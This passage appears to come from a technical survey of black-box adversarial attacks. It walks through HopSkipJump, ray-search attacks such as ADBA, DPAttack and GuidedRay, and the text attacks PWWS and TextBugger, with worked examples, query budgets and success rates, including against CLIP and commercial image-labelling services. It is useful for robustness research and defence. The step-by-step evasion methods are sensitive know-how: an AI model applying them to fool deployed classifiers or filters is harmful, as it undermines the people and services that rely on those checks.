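The average is (0.66, −0.12). The true gradient points along (1, 0), so the estimate is about 10 degrees off, closer than any of the four contributions alone. The two queries that returned the correct label contribute as much to the average as the other two. A step of 1.67 along the estimate leads to (2.64, 1.04), and the next binary search ends at (1, 0.39). The distance has fallen from 1.67 to 1.07 in one round, and the smallest possible distance is 1.

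The estimate is much less accurate for real images. If the boundary is flat, 100 random directions in a 224-by-224 colour image give an estimate whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.02, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is still ten times the cosine for a single random direction. Chen and colleagues use 100√*t* directions in round *t*, so the first round uses 100 and the fourth uses 200.

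The binary search stops slightly inside the misclassified region, where more than half of the probes return a wrong label. The attack removes this imbalance by subtracting the average φ from each φ, which makes the estimate less noisy. The recommended probes are far smaller than one brightness level per pixel, so an attacker would need larger ones against a service that accepts only ordinary image files.

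### HopSkipJump against the Boundary Attack

Chen and colleagues gave the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump the same number of queries. The table shows the median L2 distance from the original, with pixel values from 0 to 1, for 1,000 images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 100 from ImageNet. Each cell lists the Boundary Attack first and HopSkipJump second.

| Images and goal | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
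|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 6.14 / 2.46 | 5.45 / 1.67 | 1.50 / 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet), untargeted | 2.78 / 0.56 | 2.34 / 0.21 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), untargeted | 36.86 / 9.75 | 31.95 / 2.30 | 2.71 / 0.84 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50), targeted | 87.49 / 71.99 | 82.91 / 38.79 | 40.92 / 10.95 |

On ImageNet, HopSkipJump got closer to the original image with 5,000 queries than the Boundary Attack did with 20,000, for both goals. On MNIST, the Boundary Attack had almost caught up by 20,000 queries.

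The Boundary Attack also looks much slower in this table than in its own paper. An L2 distance of 31.95 is a typical change of 21 brightness levels out of 255, whereas the run that Brendel and colleagues illustrated was below 3 levels after about 4,500 queries. The table is the better guide to what an attacker can expect, because it gives medians and that run used a single image.

HopSkipJump also has a version for L-infinity distance, which the Boundary Attack does not handle well. Chen and colleagues tested it on an MNIST network that had undergone adversarial training, which means training on adversarial examples with their correct labels. With a distance limit of 0.3 and 50,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 11.0% of images. The basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats FGSM in small steps with full access to the gradients, succeeded on 7.4%.

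A label-only attack that beats a gradient-based one can be a sign of gradient masking, but here BIM may simply have been a weak attack. HopSkipJump left the defended network with 87.58% accuracy, which Chen and colleagues describe as close to the best white-box results.

They also attacked a classifier that adds random noise to each input several times and takes a majority vote. The noise made labels near the boundary unreliable, which made the binary search unstable. A coarser search fixed this. The attack was slower against this classifier, but with 2,000 queries it still succeeded on 82% of images at the same L-infinity limit.

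### Measuring distance along a ray

The second approach treats the attack as a search for the best direction. From the original image *x*, the attacker follows a straight line, or ray, in direction θ until the label changes. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* defines the distance to that point as

$$f(\theta) = \inf\left\{\lambda > 0 : x + \lambda\frac{\theta}{\lVert\theta\rVert} \text{ is misclassified}\right\}$$

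The smallest value of *f* gives the closest adversarial example. In the two-dimensional example, *f* is 1.67 in direction (3, 4), 1.41 in direction (1, 1) and 1 in direction (1, 0). It is infinite in direction (0, 1), because that ray never reaches the misclassified region.

The attacker can now minimise *f*, but finding each value takes a binary search. Sign-OPT, an attack from 2019, avoids most of these searches. To test whether a slightly different direction is better, the attacker moves the current distance along it and makes one query. If the classifier gives the wrong label, the boundary in that direction is no farther away than before. According to Liu and colleagues, Sign-OPT repeats this test for about 200 random directions and combines them based on the results, much as HopSkipJump does.

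RayS (2020) simplifies the search for L-infinity attacks. Every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount, so a direction is a list of plus and minus signs. The search starts with all plus signs, which brightens the whole image. The attacker flips the signs in one large block, measures the new distance to the boundary, and keeps the flip if the distance has fallen. The attacker then repeats this with smaller and smaller blocks. RayS still measures each distance by binary search, which takes about 10 queries.

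### ADBA: comparing two directions

An attacker choosing between two directions needs to know only which one reaches the decision boundary first. *ADBA* ("approximation decision boundary approach"; Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) uses this to avoid measuring the exact distance to the boundary.

The attacker flips two neighbouring blocks separately to get two candidate directions, then tests both at the same distance from the original image. If only one candidate fools the classifier, that one is better. If both do, the attacker tries a shorter distance. If neither does, the attacker tries a longer one, unless this is the first test, in which case neither candidate beats the current best direction.

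Suppose the current best distance is 0.40, and the boundary lies at 0.33 in direction A and at 0.22 in direction B. The attacker does not know the last two distances.

| Distance tested | A | B | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | wrong label | wrong label | go shorter |
| 0.20 | correct label | correct label | go longer |
| 0.30 | correct label | wrong label | choose B |

After six queries, the attacker knows that B is better and that its boundary is at most 0.30 away. The attacker doesn't know the exact distance, 0.22, but doesn't need it yet.

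A better choice of test distance saves more queries. If each candidate has probability *a* of fooling the classifier at the chosen distance, and the two are independent, exactly one succeeds with probability 2*a*(1 − *a*). This probability peaks at one half, when *a* is one half. The best test distance is therefore the median of the likely boundary distances, which is not always the midpoint of the range. The comparison then takes two tests on average, at two queries each. Wang and colleagues estimated the distribution of boundary distances beforehand and called this version ADBA-md. It used 3.4 to 3.9 queries per comparison in practice.

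The tests used six ImageNet classifiers, with 1,000 images for each, an L-infinity limit of 0.05 (about 13 brightness levels) and at most 10,000 queries per image. ADBA-md succeeded on 99.3% to 100% of images, with a mean of 198 to 686 queries. RayS had similar success rates but needed 470 to 1,244 queries.

In the same experiment, HopSkipJump had a success rate of only 12.7% on ResNet-50, which seems inconsistent with the results of Chen and colleagues. Their median L-infinity distance on an ImageNet ResNet-50 was 0.017 after 5,000 queries, half of Wang and colleagues' budget, so at least half of their images were well within the 0.05 limit. Wang and colleagues may have run the version of HopSkipJump that minimises L2 distance, and the two networks may also have had different weights. The 12.7% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of HopSkipJump's success rate under this limit.

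### Momentum and substitute models (December 2025)

*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* presents ARS-OPT, an attack based on Nesterov's accelerated gradient, a standard method for speeding up optimisation. Sign-OPT estimates the slope of *f* at the current direction and moves downhill. ARS-OPT also keeps a second direction, the momentum, which accumulates earlier updates. The attacker mixes the two directions, estimates the slope at the mixture, and uses that estimate to update both.

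In theory, the remaining error after *T* rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/*T*², compared with (ln *T*)/*T* for Sign-OPT. The proof assumes that *f* is smooth and convex, so it has no separate valleys where a search could get stuck. The Boundary Attack's repeated runs on one image ended at two different distances, so *f* need not be convex for real classifiers.

The experiments covered two ImageNet classifiers (Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer) and CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions. After 10,000 queries in untargeted attacks on Swin, the mean L2 distance was 7.21 for ARS-OPT and 9.90 for Sign-OPT. ARS-OPT did slightly worse than Sign-OPT on Inception-v4, at 9.30 against 8.79.

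To count as a success on CLIP, an attack had to keep its change to the image within an L2 limit of √(0.001*d*), where *d* is the number of values in the image. This allows a typical change of about 8 brightness levels per value. Within 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT succeeded on 19.4% of images and ARS-OPT on 30.7%.

Substitute models brought a larger gain. *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025) introduced Prior-OPT, which adds gradients from the attacker's own models to the random directions in a ray search. PARS-OPT adds the same gradients to ARS-OPT. With two substitute models, PARS-OPT succeeded on 78.8% of images and Prior-OPT on 73.4%. Most of the improvement over plain ARS-OPT therefore depends on the attacker having suitable substitute models.

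### A better starting direction (January 2026)

RayS and ADBA start by brightening the whole image. DPAttack, from Liu and colleagues, starts from a direction that the attacker computes from the image without querying the classifier.

The attacker divides the image into small squares and splits each into frequencies, from smooth shading to fine detail. The attacker then generates random noise that varies most at the frequencies where the image varies most. The sign of this noise at each pixel gives the starting direction. On ResNet-50, the boundary was on average 0.078 away in this direction, compared with 0.354 in ADBA's starting direction.

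Liu and colleagues attribute the shorter starting distance to a correlation between how much each frequency varies in an image and how sensitive classifiers are to it. For ResNet-50, the correlation is above 0.9 in the two colour channels but only 0.03 for brightness, and they found classifiers to be much more sensitive to brightness. The shorter distance was measured, but this explanation for it seems incomplete.

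DPAttack then searches differently from ADBA, too. Noise of this kind contains runs of neighbouring pixels with the same sign, which equal-sized blocks would split. DPAttack flips each run as a whole, which reduces the roughly 150,000 values of an ImageNet image to between 6,000 and 20,000 units.

The advantage is greatest when the attacker has very few queries. Liu and colleagues tested 200 images per model with an L-infinity limit of 0.05. The figures below are for the version of DPAttack that chooses the size of the squares automatically:

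| Model | Queries allowed | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1,000 | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| CLIP, ObjectNet photographs | 50 | 7.5% | 39.5% |
| CLIP, ObjectNet photographs | 1,000 | 61.0% | 78.5% |

They also attacked the commercial image-labelling services of Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. At the same distance limit, DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, depending on the service, and ADBA on 33% to 83%. DPAttack's successful attacks took about 20 queries on average. Both attacks did much worse on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, where DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% of images within 1,000 queries and ADBA on 45.0%.

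### Reaching a chosen label (September 2026)

A ray that leaves the correct class often enters some wrong class, but it may never enter the one a targeted attacker wants. In the ImageNet tests in *GuidedRay*, RayS had no targeted successes within 5,000 queries.

GuidedRay starts from a picture of the target class. To make the classifier label a picture of a bagel as a piano, the attacker compares it with a picture of a piano, pixel by pixel. The signs of the differences give a direction, meaning which pixels to brighten and which to darken. The attacker creates many variants of the piano picture by adding noise, rotating it, cropping it or changing its colours, and tests each resulting direction with one query at a single distance. When a query returns "piano", the attacker stops generating variants and improves that direction with the block flips of RayS.

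In a preliminary experiment on ImageNet, 10.1% of directions from target-class pictures reached the target class somewhere along the ray, compared with 0.5% of directions from other pictures. In a separate test in the same paper, 47.2% of target-class directions passed the single query. This is hard to reconcile with the 10.1% figure, since any direction that passes the single query must reach the target class.

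The main experiments used 1,000 images per dataset and allowed 5,000 queries:

| Model | L-infinity limit | HopSkipJump | Best earlier attack | GuidedRay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 51.8% | 69.5% | 81.0% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 0.03 | 16.6% | 26.1% | 30.4% |
| DenseNet-121, ImageNet | 0.2 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 40.2% |

CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. The ImageNet limit of 0.2 lets every pixel value change by up to 51 brightness levels, which a viewer would easily notice. With 30 pictures of the target class instead of one, the success rate on ImageNet rose to 77.4%. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the success rate was only 5.7%, but no earlier attack in the test exceeded 1.3%.

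### Which figures can be compared

Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and colleagues (2021), in *Back in Black*, surveyed 20 black-box attacks and worked out when their success rates are comparable. The rates depend on what the attacker can see and on the limits the experiment sets, so many comparisons between papers are invalid. The same is true of the newer attacks:

| Attack | Goal | Model | Distance limit | Queries allowed | Success rate |
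|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADBA-md | any wrong label | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 10,000 | 99.3% |
| ARS-OPT | any wrong label | CLIP | L2, √(0.001*d*) | 10,000 | 30.7% |
| DPAttack | any wrong label | ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 0.05 | 1,000 | 97.5% |
| GuidedRay | a chosen label | DenseNet-121 | L-infinity, 0.2 | 5,000 | 40.2% |

ARS-OPT was tested on a different model and under a stricter limit than ADBA-md, so its 30.7% doesn't show that it is the weaker attack. Changing every value in an image by 0.05 is within ADBA-md's limit, but the resulting L2 distance is about 1.6 times what ARS-OPT's limit allows. GuidedRay's figure can't be compared with any of the others, because its test required a chosen label and allowed much larger changes.

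The results for ADBA-md and DPAttack may not be directly comparable, even though both are for untargeted attacks on an ImageNet ResNet-50 with the same distance limit. Both papers also tested plain ADBA on a ResNet-50 and got different results. Wang and colleagues report 97.9% success and a mean of 769 queries with a budget of 10,000, while Liu and colleagues report 100% success and a mean of 249 with a budget of 5,000. Different network weights or a different choice of images could explain the discrepancy.

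Comparisons within one experiment, such as DPAttack's 55.0% against ADBA's 22.5% at 50 queries, are safer. Even then, the mean number of queries can mislead because it usually covers only successful attacks. An attack that fails on every difficult image can have a lower mean than one that eventually succeeds on them.

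## PWWS: choosing synonyms by their effect on the score

An attacker who sees confidence scores can measure how far each small change moves the score and use this to guide the search for the decision boundary. PWWS applies this to whole words, replacing them with synonyms one at a time until the predicted label changes. Ren and colleagues ruled out misspellings because a spell checker in front of the classifier could easily undo them.

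The attacker has to decide which synonym to use for each word and which words to replace first.

### How the attack works

1. Look up the synonyms of each word in WordNet, a large database that groups English words by meaning. Words without synonyms stay as they are.
2. Put each synonym into the original text, leave every other word unchanged, and query the classifier. For each word, keep the synonym that lowers the true class's score most. Call the size of that fall the word's drop, Δ*P*.
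3. Replace each word in turn with an unknown token, a placeholder for words outside the model's vocabulary, and query again. The fall in the true class's score is the word's saliency, *S*.
4. Rank the words by the priority *H*, which combines the two measurements.
5. Replace the words in that order, each with the synonym from step 2, and stop as soon as the label changes.

The priority of word *i* is its drop multiplied by the softmax of its saliency:

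$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}\cdot \Delta P_i$$

Saliency measures how much the classifier relies on a word, while the drop measures how much the attacker can lower the score with the available synonyms. The drop may be small even for a very important word.

The denominator is the same for every word in a text, so the ranking depends only on *e*^*S* × Δ*P*. Each saliency is the original score minus some other score between 0 and 1, so two saliencies in the same text can't differ by more than 1. This means *e*^*S* can differ between two words by a factor of at most *e*, about 2.7. A more ordinary saliency difference of 0.2 gives a factor of only 1.22. Δ*P* can easily differ tenfold between words, so it usually determines the order.

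### A worked example

Suppose a classifier with two classes gives a film review a score of 0.70 for "negative", and the attacker can replace three of its words:

| Word | Best synonym | Saliency | Drop | *e*^*S* × Δ*P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| awful | dreadful | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.135 |
| weak | feeble | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.276 |
| script | playscript | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.051 |

PWWS replaces "weak" first. The score for "negative" falls from 0.70 to 0.45, so the label changes to "positive" and the attack ends after one replacement.

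An attacker who ranked the words by saliency alone would start with "awful". Replacing it with "dreadful" lowers the score only to 0.60, so the label stays the same and the attacker has to replace another word. The classifier relies heavily on "awful", but "dreadful" has nearly the same effect on it.

Saliency does settle close calls. If the drop for "weak" were 0.12, its product would be 0.133, and "awful" would narrowly come first.

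### Names and numbers

Names of people, places and organisations rarely have synonyms, so PWWS has a separate rule for these named entities. The attacker lists all the entities that occur in texts of the true class, then picks the most frequent entity of the same type that is not on the list. For a place name in a positive review, for instance, the candidate would be the most common place name that never occurs in positive reviews. The attacker then compares this candidate with any synonyms in step 2.

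The rule requires a collection of labelled texts, so PWWS demands more than the term "black-box" suggests. An attacker could collect reviews with star ratings to attack a film-review classifier, but if the classifier uses a company's private categories, the attacker might have to send in many texts just to learn which labels they get.

PWWS also treats numbers as entities. Ren and colleagues show how several attacks altered the same negative review, a long complaint about a film that rates it "1/10". PWWS replaced the rating with "7", the most frequent number in positive reviews, and this one replacement changed the label. An attack that ordered words by saliency replaced 16 words, and one that followed reading order replaced 19.

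The example shows how much a good order can save, but "7" is not a synonym for "1/10". The substitution also breaks the written rule that the new entity must not occur in texts of the true class, because this negative review itself rates the photography "7 or 8 out of 10".

### Counting the queries

For a text of 200 words with five synonyms per word, the attacker needs 1,201 queries: one for the original text, 200 for the saliencies and 1,000 for the synonyms. The first replacement needs no new query, because the attacker already tested that text in step 2. Every later replacement takes one query to check the label. An attack that changes 20 words therefore uses 1,220 queries, which takes about two minutes at ten queries a second.

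PWWS uses most of its queries to test synonyms, so the query count grows with the number of words times the number of synonyms per word. A larger thesaurus gives the attacker better options but requires more queries per attack.

### Results on reviews, news and questions

Ren and colleagues tested the attack on three datasets: IMDB (positive and negative film reviews), AG's News (news items in four categories) and Yahoo! Answers (questions in ten topic categories). They attacked two older types of neural network. Convolutional networks (CNNs) detect informative short runs of words or characters, while LSTMs process a text in sequence and store information about what came before.

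The PWWS paper compares PWWS with four other attacks that also used WordNet. One picked synonyms at random, and another chose them by gradient. The other two chose synonyms by their effect on the score, but one replaced words in reading order and the other in order of saliency. The table shows each network's accuracy after each attack.

| Dataset and network | No attack | PWWS | Saliency order | Reading order | Gradient | Random |
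|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 86.55% | 5.50% | 9.64% | 10.00% | 37.43% | 45.36% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 84.86% | 2.00% | 3.93% | 3.57% | 14.57% | 37.79% |
| AG's News, character CNN | 89.70% | 56.30% | 62.45% | 58.50% | 72.14% | 67.80% |
| AG's News, word CNN | 90.56% | 56.72% | 59.70% | 60.70% | 73.63% | 74.13% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 92.00% | 53.00% | 62.50% | 62.50% | 73.80% | 74.50% |
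| Yahoo! Answers, word CNN | 96.01% | 57.71% | 66.67% | 69.15% | 80.10% | 82.09% |

PWWS did the most damage to every network. Saliency order was hardly better than reading order, doing more damage to three networks, less to two and the same to one. Most of PWWS's advantage therefore seems to come from the drops in score, as the formula suggests.

The largest fall in the table is 82.86 percentage points, for the LSTM on IMDB. The paper's introduction gives a figure of "up to 84.03%", which matches none of the rows. Ren and colleagues state an average fall of 81.05 points for IMDB, but that is the fall for the CNN alone. The average for the two networks is 81.96 points.

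These results correspond to success rates of about 94% and 98% on IMDB but only 37% to 42% on the other two datasets. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to the number of classes. Text length is another possible reason, since a short text has fewer words to replace. *Bigram and Unigram Based Text Attack via Adaptive Monotonic Heuristic Search* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives average lengths of 227 words for IMDB, 38 for AG's News and 32 for Yahoo! Answers.

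(Ren and colleagues list 278.6 words for AG's News, which can't be right for the brief news items they print. Their Yahoo! results are odd as well. Their networks were 92% and 96% accurate before the attack, whereas Yang and colleagues got about 71% from similar networks. The one Yahoo! text printed in the PWWS paper has a long list of related topics attached to the question, and such lists could make texts both longer and easier to classify.)

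PWWS also replaced the smallest share of words:

| Dataset and network | Reading order | Saliency order | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, word CNN | 15.06% | 14.38% | 3.81% |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 4.34% | 4.68% | 3.38% |
| AG's News, character CNN | 26.46% | 21.94% | 18.93% |
| AG's News, word CNN | 20.28% | 20.21% | 16.76% |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 37.14% | 39.75% | 35.10% |
| Yahoo! Answers, word CNN | 30.06% | 30.42% | 25.43% |

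Ren and colleagues describe these as very few replacements. That is fair for the film reviews, where 3.81% is about one word in 26. But on Yahoo! Answers, PWWS replaced 25% to 35% of all words, and a reader would surely notice that something was wrong. The algorithm sets no limit on the number of replacements. If the averages include failed attacks, which go through every replaceable word, the successful ones changed fewer words on average than the table shows.

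### What readers noticed

Ren and colleagues hired six workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For each network tested, the workers saw 100 original and 100 altered texts mixed together. They assigned each text to a class and rated from 1 to 5 how likely it was that a machine had modified it.

| Texts | Network's accuracy | Readers' accuracy | Machine rating |
|---|---|---|---|
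| IMDB, word CNN | 99% → 22% | 98% → 93% | 1.80 → 2.50 |
| IMDB, two-way LSTM | 86% → 12% | 93% → 88% | 1.70 → 2.08 |
| AG's News, character CNN | 81% → 69% | 63.9% → 58.0% | 2.62 → 2.89 |

On film reviews, the networks' accuracy fell by more than 70 points and the readers' by five, so most of the altered reviews still conveyed their original sentiment to readers. The news texts are weaker evidence because the network's accuracy fell by 12 points and the readers' by about six, and the readers often misclassified even the originals.

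The texts in this test were also harder to attack than those in the main experiment. The word CNN still classified 22% of the altered reviews correctly, compared with 5.50% in the main experiment. That gap is too large to be chance in a sample of 100, and Ren and colleagues don't explain it.

The workers never compared an altered text with its original, so the test doesn't show that the meaning stayed the same. A review can still be clearly negative after several of its statements have changed.

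### Transfer and retraining

An attacker who can't see the target's scores could still use PWWS in a transfer attack. Ren and colleagues tried this on IMDB. They generated adversarial examples against the word CNN and tested them on three other networks: a CNN with an extra layer, a CNN of the same design with word vectors trained elsewhere, and the LSTM.

PWWS examples transferred slightly less well to the CNN with the extra layer and to the LSTM than examples from other attacks did. One likely reason is that PWWS stops at the first label change. This leaves the altered text only just past one network's boundary, and another network's boundary will be in a slightly different place. When every attack had to replace 10% of the words, PWWS transferred much better than the others. Replacing more words after the substitute's label has changed should therefore help a text transfer.

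Ren and colleagues also used the attack for adversarial training. They generated 4,000 adversarial examples from IMDB training reviews and retrained the word CNN with increasing numbers of them. Its accuracy rose on the original test reviews and on adversarial examples from several attacks. They don't specify whether they generated the adversarial test examples before or after retraining. If they generated them before, the result shows only that the network had learned to resist old examples, and a new attack on the retrained network might still succeed.

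### Where the fixed order fails

PWWS measures every drop in the score on the original text, changing one word at a time, and doesn't remeasure after replacing a word. Because the classifier's score depends on context, one replacement can change the effect of the next, so the separate drops may not add up to the combined effect.

Suppose a review scores 0.80 for its true class and has three replaceable words, A, B and C, with equal saliencies:

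| Words replaced | True class's score |
|---|---|
| none | 0.80 |
| A | 0.60 |
| B | 0.65 |
| C | 0.68 |
| A and B | 0.62 |
| A and C | 0.48 |
| A, B and C | 0.52 |

The drops are 0.20, 0.15 and 0.12, so PWWS replaces A, then B, then C. The score goes to 0.60, then 0.62, then 0.52, and the attack fails. Replacing only A and C would have changed the label. PWWS doesn't find this combination because it never skips a word or undoes a replacement, even one that raised the score.

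Yang and colleagues designed a search that avoids this problem. After replacing A, the attacker tests each remaining word together with A and keeps the best pair, which here is A and C. This takes one query per remaining word in every round, so choosing the second word in a 200-word text can take up to 199 more queries. In their tests, this attack succeeded more often than PWWS and changed fewer words. But it also used a second source of replacements and could swap two-word phrases such as "high school", so the better results can't be attributed to the new search alone.

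Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019) proved in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification* that the general problem of finding the best combination of replacements is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as texts get longer.

They also showed that a greedy search, which always takes the best next step, does reasonably well when replacements have diminishing returns. This condition, called submodularity, means that a replacement never helps more after other replacements than it would have before them. Greedy search then raises the wrong class's score to at least 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63%, of the highest score possible with the same number of replacements. With two classes, the label changes once the wrong class's score passes 0.5. If the best choice of replacements would raise that score to 0.90, greedy search is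 sure to reach at least 0.57 and change the label, but if the best choice would reach only 0.75, the guaranteed score is 0.47, which is too low to guarantee a change.

Lei and colleagues proved diminishing returns for simplified versions of two kinds of text network, so the guarantee may not hold for a real classifier. It also applies only to a search that measures the score again after each replacement, which PWWS doesn't do. Diminishing returns can even make a fixed order worse. If five words give the classifier the same information, replacing any one of them alone may lower the score a lot, so PWWS would replace all five before trying other words.

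Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, measured how much the order matters. They gave every search the same replacement words and rules for accepting them. The table shows their results for LSTMs on Yelp reviews and on MR, a set of much shorter film-review texts. Each cell gives the success rate and the mean number of queries per successful attack. HowNet, another dictionary, offered far more usable replacements than WordNet in these tests.

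| Order of replacement | Yelp, WordNet | MR, WordNet | Yelp, HowNet | MR, HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 74.6% / 98 | 71.8% / 22 | 88.3% / 217 | 68.0% / 40 |
| Saliency | 75.8% / 204 | 72.0% / 36 | 95.2% / 222 | 81.0% / 51 |
| PWWS | 77.8% / 361 | 73.4% / 68 | 97.3% / 1,212 | 86.2% / 203 |
| Full greedy search | 80.0% / 982 | 74.2% / 59 | 98.2% / 2,611 | 87.6% / 187 |

With WordNet synonyms, the PWWS order gained only two or three points over a random order, but it needed fewer changes. On Yelp reviews with BERT, a larger language model, successful attacks changed 11.2% of words with a random order, 9.0% with a saliency order, 6.1% with the PWWS order and 4.8% with full greedy search.

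On the short MR texts, full greedy search succeeded more often than PWWS and used fewer queries. Both methods test every synonym at every position before making their first replacement, but PWWS then spends extra queries on saliency. If one or two replacements are enough, it doesn't save enough queries later to offset these. PWWS used more queries than greedy search in 8 of the 15 combinations of model, dataset and replacement source, and Yoo and colleagues question whether it is useful at all. It still has a use on long texts, since it needed less than half as many queries as greedy search on Yelp.

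### The version in TextAttack

Yoo and colleagues ran these tests with TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks that they had helped to develop. Later researchers use the library too. The experiments in *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (2025), for example, run PWWS through it with the default settings. This version differs from the original in several ways:

| | Original PWWS | TextAttack version |
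|---|---|---|
| Named entities | Swapped for a frequent entity from other classes | No special rule |
| Very common words ("the", "of") | No exemption | Never replaced |
| Choice of synonym | Once, in the original text | Again, in the text as changed so far |
| Ranking | Softmax of saliency × drop | Softmax of saliency × (1 − lowest true-class score after a swap) |

TextAttack's version of PWWS leaves out the entity rule because the rule requires the full dataset and its correct labels in advance. This makes it closer to a true black-box attack, and it has no rule that would change a rating of "1/10" to "7".

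In the procedure that Yoo and colleagues describe, when the attacker reaches a word, they test all its synonyms again with the earlier replacements in place and choose anew. This takes about five more queries per word in the 200-word example, but it partly corrects for the fact that the drops in score from single replacements don't add up to the drop from making them together. The order in which the attacker replaces the words stays fixed.

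TextAttack ranks words differently from the PWWS paper. It defines an attack's score as 1 minus the true class's score, and its ranking code uses the highest attack score after a swap without subtracting the attack score before the swap. This adds the same constant, 1 minus the original true-class score, to every drop. The constant makes the drops proportionally more similar, which gives saliency more weight in the ranking.

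In the film-review example, the constant is 0.30. If the drop for "weak" were 0.16 instead of 0.25, the original formula would give 0.177 for "weak" and 0.135 for "awful", so "weak" would come first. With the constant added, "weak" would get 1.105 × 0.46 = 0.508 and "awful" would get 1.350 × 0.40 = 0.540, so "awful" would come first.

Neither version checks which sense of a word the text uses. WordNet lists synonyms for each sense separately. For "car", NLTK's *Sample usage for wordnet*, a guide to the software TextAttack uses to read WordNet, lists "automobile" under one sense, "railcar" under another and "gondola" under a third. TextAttack's *Word Swap by swapping synonyms in WordNet* pools all the senses and drops only the phrases, so "gondola" can still replace "car" in a review of a family car. The original experiments had the same weakness. In the review with the "1/10" rating, the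 random attack turned "well shot" into "comfortably hit".

A success rate for "PWWS" in a recent paper may therefore come from a noticeably different attack than the one in the 2019 experiments. Without the entity rule, the attacker has fewer replacements to choose from, but choosing synonyms again in the changed text should make the remaining ones more effective. Ren and colleagues published no results without the entity rule, so their figures don't show how much of the original success depended on it.

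## TextBugger: misspellings and near-synonyms

PWWS avoids misspellings because a spell checker could correct them. TextBugger, which came out a few months earlier, relies mostly on misspellings. Li and colleagues call the altered words "bugs". As in PWWS, the attacker uses the classifier's scores, but first to find the important sentences and then the important words within them.

### The black-box algorithm

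1. Split the text into sentences and send each one to the classifier by itself. Discard any sentence that gets a different label from the whole text. Sort the others by their score for the true class, highest first.
2. Take the top sentence, delete each of its words in turn, and query the classifier each time. Rank the words by how much of the true class's score is lost.
3. Make several altered versions of the top word. Query the classifier with each one in place and keep the version that lowers the true class's score most.
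4. Compare the new text with the original, using a sentence encoder. If the similarity has fallen to 0.8 or less, give up. If the label has changed, the attack has succeeded. Otherwise move on to the next word, and after the last word to the next sentence.

The altered versions in step 3 come from five kinds of change:

| Change | Rule | Example for "awful" |
|---|---|---|
| Insert | Put a space inside a word of fewer than six letters | aw ful |
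| Delete | Remove a random letter, but not the first or last | awfl |
| Swap | Exchange two neighbouring letters, but not the first or last, in a word of more than four letters | afwul |
| Look-alike | Use a similar character ("1" for "l") or a neighbouring key ("n" for "m") | awfu1 |
| Neighbour | Use one of the five nearest words in a table of word vectors | terrible |

Only five-letter words qualify for both a space and a swap. Li and colleagues don't seem to have followed these rules strictly, though. Three of their examples put a space into "foolish", "awfully" and "cliches", which have seven letters each, and one swaps the last two letters of a four-letter swear word.

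Unlike PWWS, TextBugger tests each change on the already altered text, so its choices take earlier changes into account. It is crude in other ways. The attacker keeps the best of the altered versions even if all of them raise the score. The attacker also checks similarity before checking the label, and stops the attack if the similarity is too low. A text that fools the classifier at a similarity of 0.79 therefore counts as a failure, and the attacker never goes back to try the second-best change.

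### One review, with invented scores

Take the review "We saw it on Friday. The plot is awful and the acting feels stiff. The music was lovely." Suppose a word-level classifier gives it 0.88 for "negative". (All the scores in this example are invented.)

By themselves, the three sentences score 0.56, 0.95 and 0.08 for "negative". The attacker discards the third, which the classifier labels "positive", and starts with the second. Deleting "awful" lowers the review's score to 0.64, deleting "stiff" lowers it to 0.75, and no other word makes much difference. The attacker therefore alters "awful" first, and then "stiff" in the changed text:

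| Change | First word | Score | Second word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert | aw ful | 0.58 | sti ff | 0.45 |
| Delete | awfl | 0.62 | stff | 0.48 |
| Swap | afwul | 0.62 | sitff | 0.48 |
| Look-alike | awfu1 | 0.62 | st1ff | 0.48 |
| Neighbour | terrible | 0.90 | rigid | 0.53 |

"Aw ful" lowers the score most, to 0.58, which still means "negative". Adding "sti ff" lowers it to 0.45 and changes the label to "positive". If the similarity to the original is still 0.89, the attack has succeeded. It took 23 queries: one for the original review, three for the sentences, nine for the deletions and ten for the changes, assuming one neighbour per word. Checking the similarity takes no queries, because the encoder runs on the attacker's own computer.

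An attacker with full access to the model can skip the sentence queries and the deletions. This white-box version ranks all the words using the Jacobian, a table of derivatives showing how fast each class's score changes as each word's vector changes. The rest of the attack is the same. Choosing the right words matters a great deal, because altering a random 10% of the words in the white-box experiments fooled the classifiers on at most 2.7% of texts.

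### Why a misspelling works

In the example, "awfl", "afwul" and "awfu1" all get the same score because a word-level classifier gives every word outside its fixed vocabulary the same "unknown" vector. "Awful" was strong evidence for a negative label, but its unknown replacement is little evidence for any label. "Aw ful" scores differently only because it produces two unknown words instead of one.

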